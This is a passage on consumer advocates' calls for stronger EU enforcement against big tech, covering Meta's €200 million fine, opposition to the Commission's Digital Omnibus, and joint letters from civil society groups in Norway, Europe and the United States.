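None of this will work without stronger enforcement. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for offering users a choice between paying and letting their data be used for advertising. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of that year was about €43.55 billion, so the fine equalled roughly ten hours' revenue. The Council wanted heavier fines, continuing penalties for companies that do not comply and, as a last resort, break-ups. It also repeated its call for a ban on surveillance-based advertising.

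Meanwhile, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify EU legislation on data protection and AI in the name of innovation. Myrstad opposed it, and Ravna and Høgåsen wrote that it mirrored the positions of big tech lobbyists. They argued that poor enforcement, not regulation, had held back European innovation by letting dominant companies shut out their rivals. But both may have held it back, since a small company may struggle with complicated rules that a large one can afford to break.

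The Council and 58 organisations and experts asked the Norwegian government to rebalance power between consumers and companies, favour open-source software in procurement and give enforcement authorities enough resources. Sister organisations wrote to their own governments in 12 countries. The Council also wrote to the European Commission with 29 civil society groups, including BEUC and Amnesty International, to warn against deregulation and dependence on big tech. In the United States, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups wrote to selected policymakers.
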